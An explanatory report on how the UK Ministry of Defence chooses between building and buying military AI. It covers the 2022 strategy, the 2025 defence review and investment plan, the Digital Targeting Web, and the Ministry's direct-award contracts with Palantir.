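# How the UK Ministry of Defence decides whether to buy or build military AI

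## What did the 2022 strategy plan to build, and what did it plan to buy?

The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) gets its artificial intelligence from its own scientists and engineers, British firms and suppliers in the United States. For each system, officials have to decide how much to build and how much to buy. The decision matters long after delivery, because usually only the builder can repair or change the system. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2022, sets out the MoD's general approach and intentions. Budgets and contracts are decided separately.

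"Build or buy" is rarely a single decision, because an AI system has several layers. For example, Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, made an application called SPOTTER to find objects in classified satellite images. The images are the data. The computing layer is the machines, fitted with graphics processors, on which the software is trained and runs. The model is the trained program that recognises an object of interest, and the application is what the analyst uses. Integration connects all of this to the organisation's other systems, so that a detection reaches the person who needs it. The ministry thought integration was perhaps harder than developing the AI itself.

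The ministry can make each layer of a system in-house, commission it from a firm, buy it ready-made or share it with an ally, and one system can combine these sources. SPOTTER's developers trained the models and designed the application themselves, but they started from algorithms that outsiders had published for anyone to use, and used commercial processors. Conversely, a bought system may run a firm's application on the ministry's own data. Calling a system British-built therefore means little without specifying which layers British engineers built.

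In the Integrated Review of 2021, its review of security, defence and foreign policy, the government adopted an approach to technology called "own, collaborate, access". Britain would lead in and own some technologies, develop others with partners, and obtain the rest from elsewhere. The Ministry of Defence cited this approach in 2022 and applied a similar one to the components of AI. It promised to define the components for which Britain needs "onshore assured access", those it should work on first with like-minded allies, and those so common that they pose little security risk.

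"Onshore" describes where a capability is located, whoever owns it, so an American company's data centre in England is onshore. Onshore access meets at best part of the strict test for a sovereign capability, which is that the UK can use, maintain and change it without the consent of another state or a foreign firm.

### AI Now and AI Next

The Ministry of Defence divided whole systems mainly by how mature the technology was. "AI Now" covered techniques that were ready and needed little or no adaptation for military use, in areas such as finance, personnel, logistics and the analysis of surveillance data. The ministry planned to copy what worked in the private sector and use commercial off-the-shelf products for this work. "AI Next" covered research with a more distant military use. The ministry expected to run that research centrally because the risks were higher, and the Defence Science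 and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) would lead the demonstration projects.

The ministry leaned towards buying mature AI, though not firmly. It told local teams to "acquire or develop" what they needed, which left the choice with them. It initially assumed that most commercial AI Now technology might suit global competition, while AI Next would probably need more protection, possibly including onshore access "where we need operational independence". Some work fell between building and buying. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade on exercise in Estonia tried a machine-learning engine that the ministry had developed with industry to process data on terrain and surroundings. The ministry said the engine saved significant planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's.

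Under a rule based on maturity, work moves from build to buy as commercial technology improves, even if nobody has decided that independence matters less. This shift began quickly. Palantir, a US software company, signed an agreement with the ministry in the same year as the strategy. In evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinises the ministry, it wrote that other armed forces and private companies were already using several capabilities that the ministry had classed as AI Next, according to the committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). The AI company Faculty added that progress in large language models had made some of the strategy's key assumptions obsolete. Both firms sell to defence and stand to gain if the ministry buys sooner, but the committee agreed that parts of the strategy were out of date.

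The ministry foresaw the danger of depending on suppliers. It promised to champion open architectures, which are designs with published interfaces that let a buyer join and swap parts from different suppliers. It hoped to avoid vendor lock-in, where changing supplier is so expensive or disruptive that the buyer stays. The ministry also proposed measures to keep data that partners generate "accessible to Defence", a weaker commitment than saying defence would own it.

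How much such promises protect a buyer depends on its bargaining power, which differs between AI and warships. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told the Defence Committee's inquiry that the ministry has considerable leverage over the large traditional contractors, because it is their main customer, but less over a company that sells the same software to many civilian clients. Software supplied as a continuing service also ties buyer and seller together more closely than a vehicle does after delivery.

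The ministry called the United States "our most important international partner" and made it the top priority for joint AI research and capability work, particularly through the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. This was a commitment to cooperation between governments and did not oblige the ministry to buy American products. It may still have slightly favoured them, because the ministry also wanted its systems to exchange data with those of its allies, which gives some advantage to products the allies already use.

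### The Defence AI Centre

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) did much of the work of coordinating this approach. Boris Johnson announced it as prime minister in 2020, and it began initial operations in April 2022. It drew on expertise from Dstl and from the Ministry of Defence's digital and equipment-buying organisations. The ministry tasked it with championing AI across defence, enabling and coordinating the rapid development and scaling of projects, and providing shared data services and expertise. A separate policy unit, which dates from 2018, set the rules on how defence may develop and use AI.

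The ministry also gave the centre, in a single clause, the task of "determining our requirement for in-house or on-shore assured capability". With a thorough assessment, a local team would know which layers it may buy from any supplier and which it must keep in-house or on-shore. In January 2025 the Defence Committee was still asking the ministry to study some of the same questions by mapping the adequacy and resilience of its computing power, secure cloud, data centres, semiconductor supply and access to frontier AI models.

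It is doubtful that the DAIC could have enforced an answer. The ministry had left most delivery to the individual services and equipment programmes. The head of the DAIC was a one-star officer, the rank of a brigadier, which the Defence Committee took as a sign of the centre's limited influence. The trade body techUK said it was unclear whether the DAIC could mandate an approach across the services, which had their own AI centres. Witnesses from industry did not know where the DAIC was based or whether it had premises. They still mostly welcomed it, and Palantir's Phil Morris credited it with "significant strides" in its first years. The committee wanted the centre to have its own building, and it wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead the wider change.

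### Two systems from the state's own workshop

SPOTTER is one example of building. The Centre for Intelligence Innovation, which developed it, had its own purpose-built computers. The team tried several open-source object-detection frameworks, including YOLO and Mask R-CNN, and trained models on the objects its analysts cared about. The software could then monitor a location around the clock for changes in activity. The team also built its own modular application around the models. The modular design was useful when a sister project, SQUINTER, set out to do the same with radar images. The Ministry of Defence planned to run the SQUINTER models inside the SPOTTER application so that analysts would have one interface for both.

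The state thus holds the trained models and the application. It does not own the published algorithms they are built on, but no supplier can switch those off, and staff can retrain a model when the targets change. This gives the state operational control, the ability to keep a system running, change it or replace it without a supplier's consent. However, the ministry must keep people who understand the system, because there is no vendor to support it.

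The ministry has a different arrangement for SAPIENT, a standard it owns for networks of sensors that guard a base or watch a street. In an ordinary camera system, an operator watches the feeds and directs the cameras. Under SAPIENT, each sensor module makes small decisions itself, such as where to look and whether to zoom in, while a separate decision-making module combines the reports and assigns the sensors their tasks. The standard sets how the modules communicate, so that firms can compete to supply either kind. The ministry reported that some components worked together in trials as soon as the operators connected them.

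Here the state owns only the interface document, the test tools and some research versions of the modules. Suppliers can keep the workings of their own products secret, so the ministry may be unable to repair a supplier's sensor module, but it can replace it with a rival's. Owning the standard takes far fewer specialists than writing every module in-house. It also protects the ministry against lock-in, but it would help much less if only one firm made a good decision-making module.

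### Delivery up to early 2025

Dstl carried out the kind of research the strategy had assigned to it. By February 2025 it had delivered the last year of a four-year AI programme, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Dstl* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question. The wider record was weaker. The Defence Committee described a "say-do gap" in which the ministry called AI transformative but treated it as a novelty. The committee judged the strategy's ambitions sound but found no clear plan for achieving them. It recommended that Britain specialise where it is strong rather than try to match the scale of the American or Chinese AI sectors. If ministers accept that advice, they also accept that Britain will continue to get some AI from abroad.

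The minister for defence procurement and senior officials gave evidence to the Defence Sub-Committee on 19 March 2024, well before the report appeared (*Oral evidence*, 2024). The government replied formally to the report on 4 April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025).

Shortages of skills hurt buying as well as building. RAND Europe told the inquiry that technical knowledge was concentrated in Dstl and the DAIC, while senior officials in the front-line commands had the power to buy systems. The people choosing products were therefore often not those best able to judge them. Witnesses also said public salaries were well below the market rate. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, replied that a new pay framework matched the median private-sector rate and could add up to £18,000 a year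 for staff in certain grades. The ministry appointed a lead for AI talent in June 2024, but was still working on the skills framework it had promised in 2022. The Defence Committee found very little information on which skills the ministry thought it needed.

The ministry promised cloud services for data classified as Secret by the end of 2022 but missed the date. Lincoln said that a Secret cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but did not explain what it offered AI developers. The delay matters to the choice between suppliers because a small firm without access to a secure government cloud has to find its own secure computing, which a large company is more likely to have already.

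The Ministry of Defence admitted in 2022 that its data was "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded", and the Defence Committee found many of the same problems more than two years later. Contractors and allies held much of the data that could train defence models, so even a team with the skills and machines to build them might not have enough to train them on. The ministry's 2021 data strategy set four goals for 2025, and the committee asked for a progress report on them by July of that year.

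Simona Soare of Lancaster University estimates that small firms make up 75 to 80 per cent of British AI companies. Small firms told the Defence Committee that contracts were slow and that they waited a long time for security clearance. The AI company Faculty said that clearance had improved, but that certifying a small firm's computer systems remained a serious obstacle. The committee concluded that the ministry was good at paying for prototypes but poor at turning them into equipment in service, and proposed a fund for this later stage within the existing procurement budget. The ministry had some reason for caution, since Soare also reported that fewer than one start-up in five lasts four years. The ministry's own remedy was a procurement model, published in February 2024, under which it would field a basic version quickly and improve it in stages. When the committee reported, the new Labour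 government had not confirmed that it would keep the model.

None of this shows how much the ministry built and how much it bought, and the ministry had no figure either. The Ministry of Defence (2024) told Parliament that the DAIC was monitoring more than 250 research and development projects, but that it did not collect statistics on the share carried out by small firms. Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the inquiry, told a fellow MP that "we still do not have a clear picture" of the ministry's work on AI, in an exchange reproduced in Julian Lewis' *Defence Ministry Defence Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2024 another MP asked for the split between public and private involvement. The defence minister Maria Eagle replied in January 2025 that most projects mix the two. *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI* (Allison, 2025) quotes her as saying that the split across defence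 is "not currently tracked". Contract counts do not show the split either, because the Ministry of Defence (2026) reported two AI contracts awarded since July 2024 but said that many others contain AI without being labelled as AI contracts.

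## What has the ministry committed to since the 2025 defence review?

The government published its Strategic Defence Review, led by three people from outside the ministry, in June 2025. Ministers accepted all 62 recommendations, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), but this did not commit any money. The ministry published budgets on 30 June 2026 in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), and it describes them as indicative. It signs contracts separately and can still defer, rescope or cancel any programme in the plan.

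### The review's promises

The reviewers' most ambitious digital recommendation was to deliver a Digital Targeting Web in 2027. This network would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. The reviewers recommended it partly because they thought a single mission with a deadline would force progress on defence's loss of central funding for digital work, inconsistent use of technical standards and shortage of people with key digital skills.

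The ministry gave two versions of the price. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (Ministry of Defence, 2025) gives it as "up to £1bn", but John Healey, then defence secretary, wrote "more than £1bn" in the review's foreword. He used the higher wording again in Parliament (Ministry of Defence, *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*).

The reviewers also asked for a protected Defence AI Investment Fund to speed up the most promising uses of AI. The Ministry of Defence accepted this in June 2025. In October it reported "good progress" but left the fund's scope to be decided in the investment plan.

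The reviewers also recommended faster buying. The ministry took 6.5 years on average to award a contract for projects worth more than £20 million. The reviewers proposed two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for "rapid commercial exploitation", the quick purchase of technology that companies have already developed. The three-month group would include much software, but was not limited to it. To stop large platforms from using up the money, the reviewers recommended spending at least 10 per cent of the equipment procurement budget on novel technology every year.

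Slow buying also affects who can sell. A member of the review team writes in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) that Britain has a narrow base of large suppliers because only they have the balance sheets to survive the procurement cycle. Faster contracts should therefore help small British firms, but they should also help any other company with a finished product, which a large American software firm is likely to have.

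The reviewers leaned towards buying rather than building. They backed a new body, UK Defence Innovation, with a ring-fenced budget of at least £400 million a year, to find and buy commercial products from Britain and allied countries, including ones that were merely "good enough". They wanted Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, to shift its internal work to a few problems where sovereign ownership and skills are crucial. They listed chemical and biological defence, unconventional weapons, counter-terrorism technology and unique test facilities, but not AI.

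The review still expected front-line personnel to build their own applications on a common digital platform. Even after the review's advice on Dstl, the ministry says in its investment plan that it wants the laboratory to keep enough skill in-house to remain an "intelligent customer", able to judge what it is buying.

### One target's path through the web

Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher that has just moved within range of British troops. The image goes into a secure cloud that all the services can access. Imagery software identifies the launcher, and geospatial analysis fixes its position on a shared map. A commander then sees which weapons could be used against it, whichever service owns them. The review's examples were an F-35 aircraft, a drone and an offensive cyber operation. AI would help to sort the data and speed up the decision. After the strike, new sensor data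 is used to check whether it worked.

Most of these steps already exist within one service or another. The web would connect them, so that a sensor on a ship could direct an aircraft or a drone. The ministry can swap one camera or recognition model for a rival's, but the connections would be the hardest part to replace because every sensor and weapon would depend on the shared data layer and the software that matches targets to weapons.

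The Army's Project ASGARD is an early working part of the web. It links existing equipment, such as armoured vehicles, with drones, AI and long-range weapons. Soldiers used parts of it during Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia in May 2025, and the British force stationed there now uses it. The Ministry of Defence says ASGARD has cut the time it takes to detect a target, decide and strike, but gives no figure. The ministry spent about £100 million on the project over two years and plans to spend another £370 million by 2030.

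In the plan, the ministry names one company, ARX Robotics UK, as a partner in the ASGARD exercise. ASGARD combines equipment the Army already had with products from industry, but the ministry does not say which firms supply the software that connects them, or who controls it. It says only that the market for AI is competitive and includes "non-traditional suppliers". The Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force have their own digital projects, EVE and NEXUS. If each service chooses its connecting software separately, the web will have to connect those systems as well.

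### British suppliers and offsets

The government's Defence Industrial Strategy followed in September 2025. According to the ministry's investment plan, carrying out the strategy includes a new offsets regime, which would require foreign sellers to create jobs and other benefits in Britain in return for contracts. The regime was still subject to consultation in June 2026. The ministry has also promised to raise its direct spending with small and medium-sized firms by 50 per cent, or £2.5 billion, by 2028.

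An offset can bring jobs and skills to Britain, but it doesn't give the ministry the right to change a seller's software or to keep it running without the seller. A purchase could therefore meet the offset rules in full while leaving operational control abroad.

The ministry reports that 94 per cent of the value of its major contracts since July 2024 went to "UK-based" firms, a term that describes where a company operates and could include the British subsidiary of an American company. In the plan, the ministry promises to "buy British by default" in priority sub-sectors and to publish a definition of a British company. It wants to favour firms with a "genuine, substantive presence" in the country. If the final definition requires only a presence, foreign-owned suppliers could still benefit from the preference.

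### What the investment plan funds

The ministry originally promised the plan for autumn 2025, but it appeared more than six months late (techUK, 2026). It covers the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 and a total defence budget of £298 billion.

Summaries of the ministry's digital spending conflict. The plan's spending table lists £1.8 billion for the Digital Targeting Web and £5.5 billion for the Digital Backbone, the networks and infrastructure underneath it. techUK's *deftech and the dip* lists £1.8 billion for the backbone and £740 million for the web. The ministry contributed to the confusion by listing £420 million for the backbone and £740 million for the web among its "most transformative investments", directly below its table, without explaining how those sums relate to the larger ones. The smaller sums may be new money within the totals, or only the parts that the ministry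 wanted to highlight.

| Budget line | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | In-house work or purchases? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Backbone | £5.5bn | The plan gives no split |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8bn | The plan gives no split |
| UK Defence Innovation | £1.6bn | Mostly outside firms and universities |
| Core science and technology | £2.1bn | Research; the plan gives no split between Dstl and outsiders |
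| Project ASGARD | £370m | Involves industry; the plan gives no split |
| Taskforce RAID | £100m | Military and scientific staff working with industry; no split |
| Project FRONTIER and other enablers | £100m | The plan gives no split |
| AI for land command and control | £80m | Pays for applications; the plan does not say who will write them |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20m | The plan does not say |

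The funding for UK Defence Innovation is the most clearly intended for outside suppliers, because its purpose is to work with start-ups, growing firms and universities. The plan does not give enough detail to tell how much of the two largest spending lines, worth £7.3 billion together, will pay public employees to build things and how much will pay companies.

The four lines in the plan's AI chapter, starting with Taskforce RAID, add up to £300 million, or about a tenth of one per cent of the defence budget. Total AI spending is higher, because the ministry also pays for AI inside larger programmes such as fighter aircraft and uncrewed ships. The ministry's separate count of novel technology includes about £3.6 billion for "AI and autonomy" over the four years. By that count, the ministry exceeds the 10 per cent target every year, and the share rises from 12 to 16 per cent. However, the largest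 category over the period is "Other", at about £3.9 billion, so it is hard to check how novel all of the spending is.

Taskforce RAID, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, dates from June 2026. It works on four problems that the military commands chose: automating operational planning, controlling swarms of uncrewed systems, combining intelligence from many sources, and understanding the electromagnetic environment when an enemy jams signals. Teams work in sprints of six to nine months. The taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, which gives it more seniority than the DAIC had under its one-star head.

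The taskforce also seems to serve as the protected AI fund that the reviewers recommended. The ministry labels it "AI investment fund" in the plan's summary, and its ring-fenced budget averages £25 million a year. The reviewers had set no amount, so the ministry has technically met the recommendation. But a fund of this size can more easily pay for trials and early versions than for equipping a whole service, which the Defence Committee had already identified as a weakness of the ministry.

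The ministry describes Project FRONTIER as the "enduring means" of providing decision-support applications at every security classification. It links the project's larger budget to a shortage of computing power, which it calls a critical limit on modern capability. The £100 million budget also covers unnamed "other enablers", so the project's own share is unclear.

The ministry calls the DAIC its "enduring centre for AI delivery" and promises to invest in specialist AI staff. This is its clearest commitment to in-house work, yet the AI chapter includes no budget line for the centre. The ministry also plans to cut civil service staff costs by at least 10 per cent by 2030, though it intends to keep building digital skills, and it is removing nearly £1 billion of consultancy and other outside help from its plans over three years. If it loses contractors faster than it gains specialists, it may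 end up buying more finished products because it has too few people to build them. It already has more than 3,000 digital, data, cyber and technology specialists, led by Dan Rodenhurst, whom it named as its digital chief in August 2026, according to Civil Service World's *New MoD chief digital and information officer named* (2026).

The ministry has made progress on some smaller promises. It launched its three-speed procurement system in April 2026. In November it opened an online marketplace to help small firms find test facilities (Singsit, 2026, *UK MoD launches online portal to speed up defence tech trials*), meeting a deadline set in the plan.

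### The leadership's letter on AI

Three weeks before the plan appeared, Healey and the ministry's four most senior leaders sent all defence staff a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). They said they would "look to create" a fast, modular way of buying AI that would use open architectures, avoid vendor lock-in, work across several suppliers and cause as little friction as possible for "sovereign" small firms. They also promised to work with the US government to help Britain get access to American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and aimed to offer frontier models at all security classifications as soon as possible.

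These aims are partly compatible. With a modular design, the ministry could use an American model today and replace it later without rebuilding the rest of the application. But if only American models are good enough for a task, the ministry would still depend on American firms and the US government's consent after changing supplier.

On 2 December 2026 the government announced a £3.1 million contract that puts the modular idea into practice. The British firm Arondite is to supply software that would let defence swap AI models from different suppliers without changing the underlying systems. The details come from Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), an article that an AI system drafted from the government's announcement. The money comes from a wider government programme to support British AI companies, under which suppliers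 keep the intellectual property. The ministry could therefore switch models but would depend on Arondite for the software that lets it do so, unless the contract provides otherwise.

The letter also promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, with detailed plans from each area of defence. The ministry repeated the promise in the investment plan, which came out after Dan Jarvis had succeeded Healey, but it does not appear to have published the document by early December 2026. The document's absence matters because neither the letter nor the plan's AI chapter settles which AI capabilities Britain must keep in-house or onshore, a question the ministry gave the DAIC in 2022.

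### The Secret cloud and the web so far

The targeting web cannot work as designed without a place to store and share Secret-level data across all the services. The ministry missed its end-of-2022 deadline for a Secret cloud but had one on its own premises from early 2023. The 2025 defence review still called for "rapid progress in delivering the Secret Cloud". In June 2026 the ministry described a "Defence-wide Secret Cloud" as the foundation of the targeting web and expected a first usable version later that year.

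It is unclear whether these are all one programme. The reviewers seemed to be urging on existing work, which suggests some continuity, but the word "defence-wide" may distinguish a new service from a smaller one that was already running. If it is the same programme, its first defence-wide version will come about four years after the original date. If it is a new one, the ministry spent those years with a Secret cloud that did not serve the whole of defence. The ministry names no cloud supplier in the plan's chapter on the backbone and the web, so the chapter does not show whether it is building the service, renting it or doing both.

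The targeting web has made more progress than the cloud's history might suggest. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute, assessed it in November 2026. Its report, *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, found significant progress in the concept and the technical integration, but gaps in putting the ambitions into practice. RUSI describes the web as a continuing set of digital services that was never meant to end in a single product.

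That makes the 2027 deadline difficult to test. The ministry could connect a few systems that year and reasonably say that it had delivered a targeting web, though not one that spans the armed forces. It does not repeat the date in the plan's chapter on the targeting web, and it places "full operating capability" between 2030 and 2035, when it intends to spend at least another £17 billion on the web and the backbone. The commitment for 2026 is also unclear. In the plan, the ministry promises a first usable version of the cloud that year, but RUSI describes a government commitment to a first version of the web itself.

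Several of RUSI's recommendations directly concern the choice of suppliers. It wants the ministry to publish the web's reference architecture and standards, so that the services and industry have a common framework for integration and buying. It also wants regular channels between the programme and industry, so that they rely less on informal relationships. Until firms can see the interfaces, those already working on the web know best what will fit, and a small British company may struggle to design a replacement for any part of it.

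## What has the ministry bought from Palantir, and why without competition?

Palantir's relationship with the ministry dates from at least 2015 (Colbert, *Revealed*, 2026), long before anyone proposed a targeting web. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told MPs on 10 February 2026 that the ministry uses Palantir's tools every day for operations and wider data analysis (debate record in Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

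The software brings together data that an organisation keeps in separate systems. According to a 2022 Palantir press release, which David Allen Green quotes in Empty City's *Land and Expand*, it cleans the data and maps it to an "ontology", a model made up of objects, their properties and the relationships between them. Suppose one database lists a frigate's crew, another its spare parts and a third its repairs. In the ontology, the frigate is a single object linked to all three, so a planner can test what would happen if a repair took two weeks longer.

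Palantir mainly supplies the integration layer and the applications that run on it, while the ministry supplies the data. Much of the data mapping is specific to defence, so a new supplier would have to redo it.

### From a two-week trial to the whole department

In 2022 the ministry placed at least three orders with Palantir through frameworks, which are lists of approved suppliers and terms that let public bodies buy without a full tender. In the largest, Navy Command Headquarters ordered a year of software services for £10 million, according to Contracts Finder (2022), the government's website for contract notices.

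A smaller order, for the military's medical services, grew out of a two-week trial with Palantir. The services had no reliable system for tracking their staff's training and deployments. The ministry considered the trial successful and paid £250,000 for a trial application, according to another Contracts Finder notice. The application would show the whole medical workforce by rank, unit, health and clinical competence, and help planners match staff to predicted demand. The notice has a different Palantir company number from the ministry's main contracts, possibly because of a clerical error. The third order, also for £250,000, paid for a study of the workforce, according to Contracts Finder.

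In November 2022 the ministry awarded Palantir an enterprise agreement, a single contract that licenses software for use across the whole department. It covered demand "at all security classifications" for three years, according to Contracts Finder (2023). Palantir said any part of UK defence could use the software, as The Stack reported. This probably gave the company an advantage, because a team that needed a data tool could start with one already licensed, while choosing a rival's would have required a new purchase.

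| Arrangement | Period | Value | How the ministry made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy Command software order | March 2022 to March 2023 | £10m | Framework order |
| Medical workforce trial | June to November 2022 | £250,000 | Framework order |
| Workforce study | July 2022 to July 2023 | £250,000 | Framework order |
| First enterprise agreement | December 2022 to November 2025 | £75.2m | Negotiated without advertising |
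| Strategic partnership | Signed September 2025 | None | Non-binding arrangement |
| Second enterprise agreement | April 2026 to March 2029 | £240.6m | Direct award |

The published dates leave a four-month gap between the two enterprise agreements. The ministry may have extended the first agreement, since Pollard described its use of the software as continuous.

### The partnership's two figures

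Healey signed the strategic partnership as defence secretary on 18 September 2025. The government's announcement, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* (2025), gives two large sums for money moving in opposite directions.

Palantir planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain, make London its European defence headquarters and create up to 350 jobs, of which up to 200 would be at Palantir and the rest elsewhere in British defence technology. The partners would also identify opportunities in UK defence that "could be worth up to £750 million over the next five years", which is a ceiling on possible sales to the ministry.

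Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, blurred the distinction between the two in the same announcement by saying that the partnership would see "up to £750m invested" in defence technology. Pollard later dropped the "up to" when he told MPs that the government had secured "£1.5 billion investment".

Neither the £1.5 billion nor the £750 million is a contractual commitment. In a written answer of 27 February 2026, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, Pollard called the partnership "non-binding" and said it did not commit the ministry to any programme or spending. If the arrangement binds neither side, Palantir's £1.5 billion is also only a statement of intent. The later enterprise agreement obliges Palantir to meet commitments on jobs, skills and small suppliers, which the ministry reviews every three months, but the public notice does not mention the £1.5 billion. It is unclear whether the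 agreement's £240.6 million counts towards the £750 million.

Pollard told the Commons that the ministry had negotiated the partnership "as part of the development of the new enterprise agreement", but in his written answer he said that officials had negotiated the agreement after the partnership, through a separate process. He added that Healey's briefing for a meeting with Karp had mentioned the coming agreement but that the two men had not discussed it. The order of the negotiations matters because, as Green argues, a promise to invest elsewhere in the economy should not help a company win a contract.

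In the announcement, the government also said it expected Palantir and the armed forces to develop tools for intelligence, decision support and targeting. It said some of these would form part of the Digital Targeting Web, which would have many other suppliers.

### The case for a direct award

The Procurement Act 2023 normally requires public bodies to hold a competition. To give a contract to a chosen supplier without one, known as a direct award, they usually need a ground listed in Schedule 5 to the Act. According to the government's *Guidance* on direct awards (2026), they must also publish a transparency notice first so that other firms can examine the reasons.

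The ministry published its transparency notice for the second enterprise agreement at 1.39 pm on 17 December 2025. Fourteen minutes later it published the award notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), which started a pause before signing, called a standstill. The standstill lasted eight working days over Christmas and ended on 30 December, and the ministry signed the agreement that day.

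In the transparency notice, the Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), officials relied on two paragraphs of Schedule 5:

- Paragraph 6 applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier can provide what the buyer needs and there is no reasonable alternative.
- Paragraph 7 applies when an existing supplier extends or partly replaces what it already provides. The buyer must show that a new supplier's product would be different or incompatible, and that this would cause disproportionate technical difficulties in operation or maintenance.

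For both, the ministry said that its data systems use Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir can license and fully support. To change supplier, the ministry would have to rebuild that architecture, have the new system accredited at the required security levels and retrain its staff. It said this would be expensive, disrupt current operations and planning, and damage its ability to work with NATO allies that also use Palantir.

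The government's guidance recognises these reasons. It gives military interoperability as an example of a technical reason and accepts that incompatible systems can require costly redesign. But whether the purchase meets paragraph 6 depends on how the ministry defines its need. Only Palantir can license and support its own software, but if the ministry needs any software that joins up defence data, other firms might be able to supply it. In the notice, the ministry named no alternatives and mostly explained why leaving Palantir would be difficult.

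Paragraph 7 is easier to satisfy, and an earlier purchase can help. Once the ministry has bought the software, staff connect their data to it, build applications, obtain security approval and learn to use the result. When the contract ends, a rival would have to reproduce all that work, and that difficulty becomes the legal reason for not inviting rivals. Unlike paragraph 8, which covers repeat purchases of similar goods or services, paragraph 7 does not require the supplier to have won the original work in a competition. The ministry could therefore use the consequences of an unadvertised purchase in 2022 to justify another direct award in 2025, and it could have a stronger case in 2029.

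Green blames the ministry for this position and thinks Palantir did what any rational, if cynical, company would do. He notes that the 2022 contract lists a schedule called "Exit Management Plan", which would normally set out how the buyer can move to another supplier. The ministry has not published the schedule, and Green infers that any plan was too weak to allow a competition in 2025. That seems likely, though even a good plan would have left the ministry with some of the cost of rebuilding and retraining. A commentator in RUSI's *Times Radio* (2026) said departments across government have the same problem, because they create dependencies and then effectively have to renew.

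### Different grounds after signing

On 23 January 2026 the ministry published a further notice, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), with a different legal ground: "qualifying defence contract new award rather than modification". This ground, in paragraph 19 of Schedule 5, lets the ministry sign a new contract where the law would have allowed it to amend an existing one.

That ground does not fit the facts well. According to the guidance, in practice it is for contracts that suppliers originally won in competition, and Palantir did not win the 2022 agreement that way. By its published dates, that agreement had also expired a month before the ministry signed the new one. The ministry would struggle to present three more years at more than three times the value as a minor amendment, although the Act also allows some larger changes, such as those for additional goods or unforeseeable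 circumstances.

Officials may have picked the wrong ground from a list, since they also referred readers back to the reasons in the transparency notice. The data record from the Cabinet Office (2026) shows that they edited the notice the same afternoon, changing "intends to award" to "has awarded", but left the ground unchanged.

Ministers' explanations also varied. In written answers published on Parallel Parliament, Pollard cited paragraphs 6 and 7 on 17 February, but only paragraph 7 and the need to keep critical capabilities running on 4 March. The March explanation is easier to defend because the ministry has to show only that changing supplier would be too disruptive, not that nobody else could do the work.

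UK Defence Journal's *Baroness warns of unpleasant smell over Palantir contract* reports that Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the House of Lords, said the ministry based the direct award on its judgement of Palantir's capabilities and delivery record. Those are good reasons to choose a supplier, but they would not normally justify skipping a competition.

Pollard also said that, in general, the ministry would use foreign suppliers where no British firm could do the work, or where a foreign firm could do it faster, better or cheaper. Without a competition, people outside the ministry cannot easily check whether Palantir met either condition.

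### What the software costs

The ministry's first enterprise agreement with Palantir averaged about £25 million a year, and the second averages £80.2 million. The second agreement's yearly average is about 60 per cent more than the combined budgets for Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER, which average £50 million a year.

The comparison is rough. The Palantir figure is the value of a signed three-year contract, while the programme budgets are indicative, cover four years and include some other work. The contract pays for software already in daily use, and much of that may be ordinary data management, whereas the taskforce develops new uses of AI. The sums could overlap if either programme pays for work on Palantir's platform. The ministry's notices also give the contract's value as £240.6 million both with and without VAT, so it is unclear whether the figure includes tax.

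The ministry has not publicly explained why the annual value more than tripled. The new agreement may cover more users or more work. One of its performance measures is whether Palantir meets the requirements of specific programmes, which suggests the agreement covers more than basic licences. When the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley accused Palantir of "hiking up the price", Pollard replied that the service met a clear military need and that the ministry kept all its contracts under review. In a written answer published on Parallel Parliament, he said the cost fell within the ministry's existing budgets for the next three financial years.

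The ministry was already paying Palantir more than the value of the first agreement. Colbert found £196 million of ministry spending with Palantir from April 2021 to 2026, or about £39 million a year. The new agreement would roughly double that annual spending, which would rise further if the ministry kept placing other orders alongside it. The four contracts from 2022 add up to only about £86 million, so some £110 million of Colbert's total must have come from other orders or extensions.

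The Financial Times also found that the ministry had spent £186 million over the past decade that its published contracts do not account for (Amin, 2026, *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*). That figure covers a longer period than Colbert's total and only the unexplained spending, so the two can't be added together. Amin gives no reply from the ministry on the £186 million.

Pollard calls Palantir "a strategic supplier" to the ministry, but the company is not on the Cabinet Office's list of strategic suppliers. Each company on that list has a government representative who oversees its dealings with the state. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office said it had no plans to add Palantir, Colbert reports.

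### The Washington meeting

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, met Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, in Washington. Peter Mandelson, then British ambassador to the United States, also attended. Palantir was a client of Global Counsel, a lobbying firm in which Mandelson held shares at the time, according to the Conservative defence spokesman James Cartlidge. MPs asked whether Starmer knew of the connection and whether anyone had taken minutes.

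Pollard replied that Mandelson "had no influence on the decision" and that Healey alone had decided to award the contract. He left questions about minutes and what Starmer knew to Downing Street, and noted that an earlier defence secretary, Ben Wallace, had also met Karp. He later said in writing that no ministers or former officials with prior links to Palantir had taken part in the procurement.

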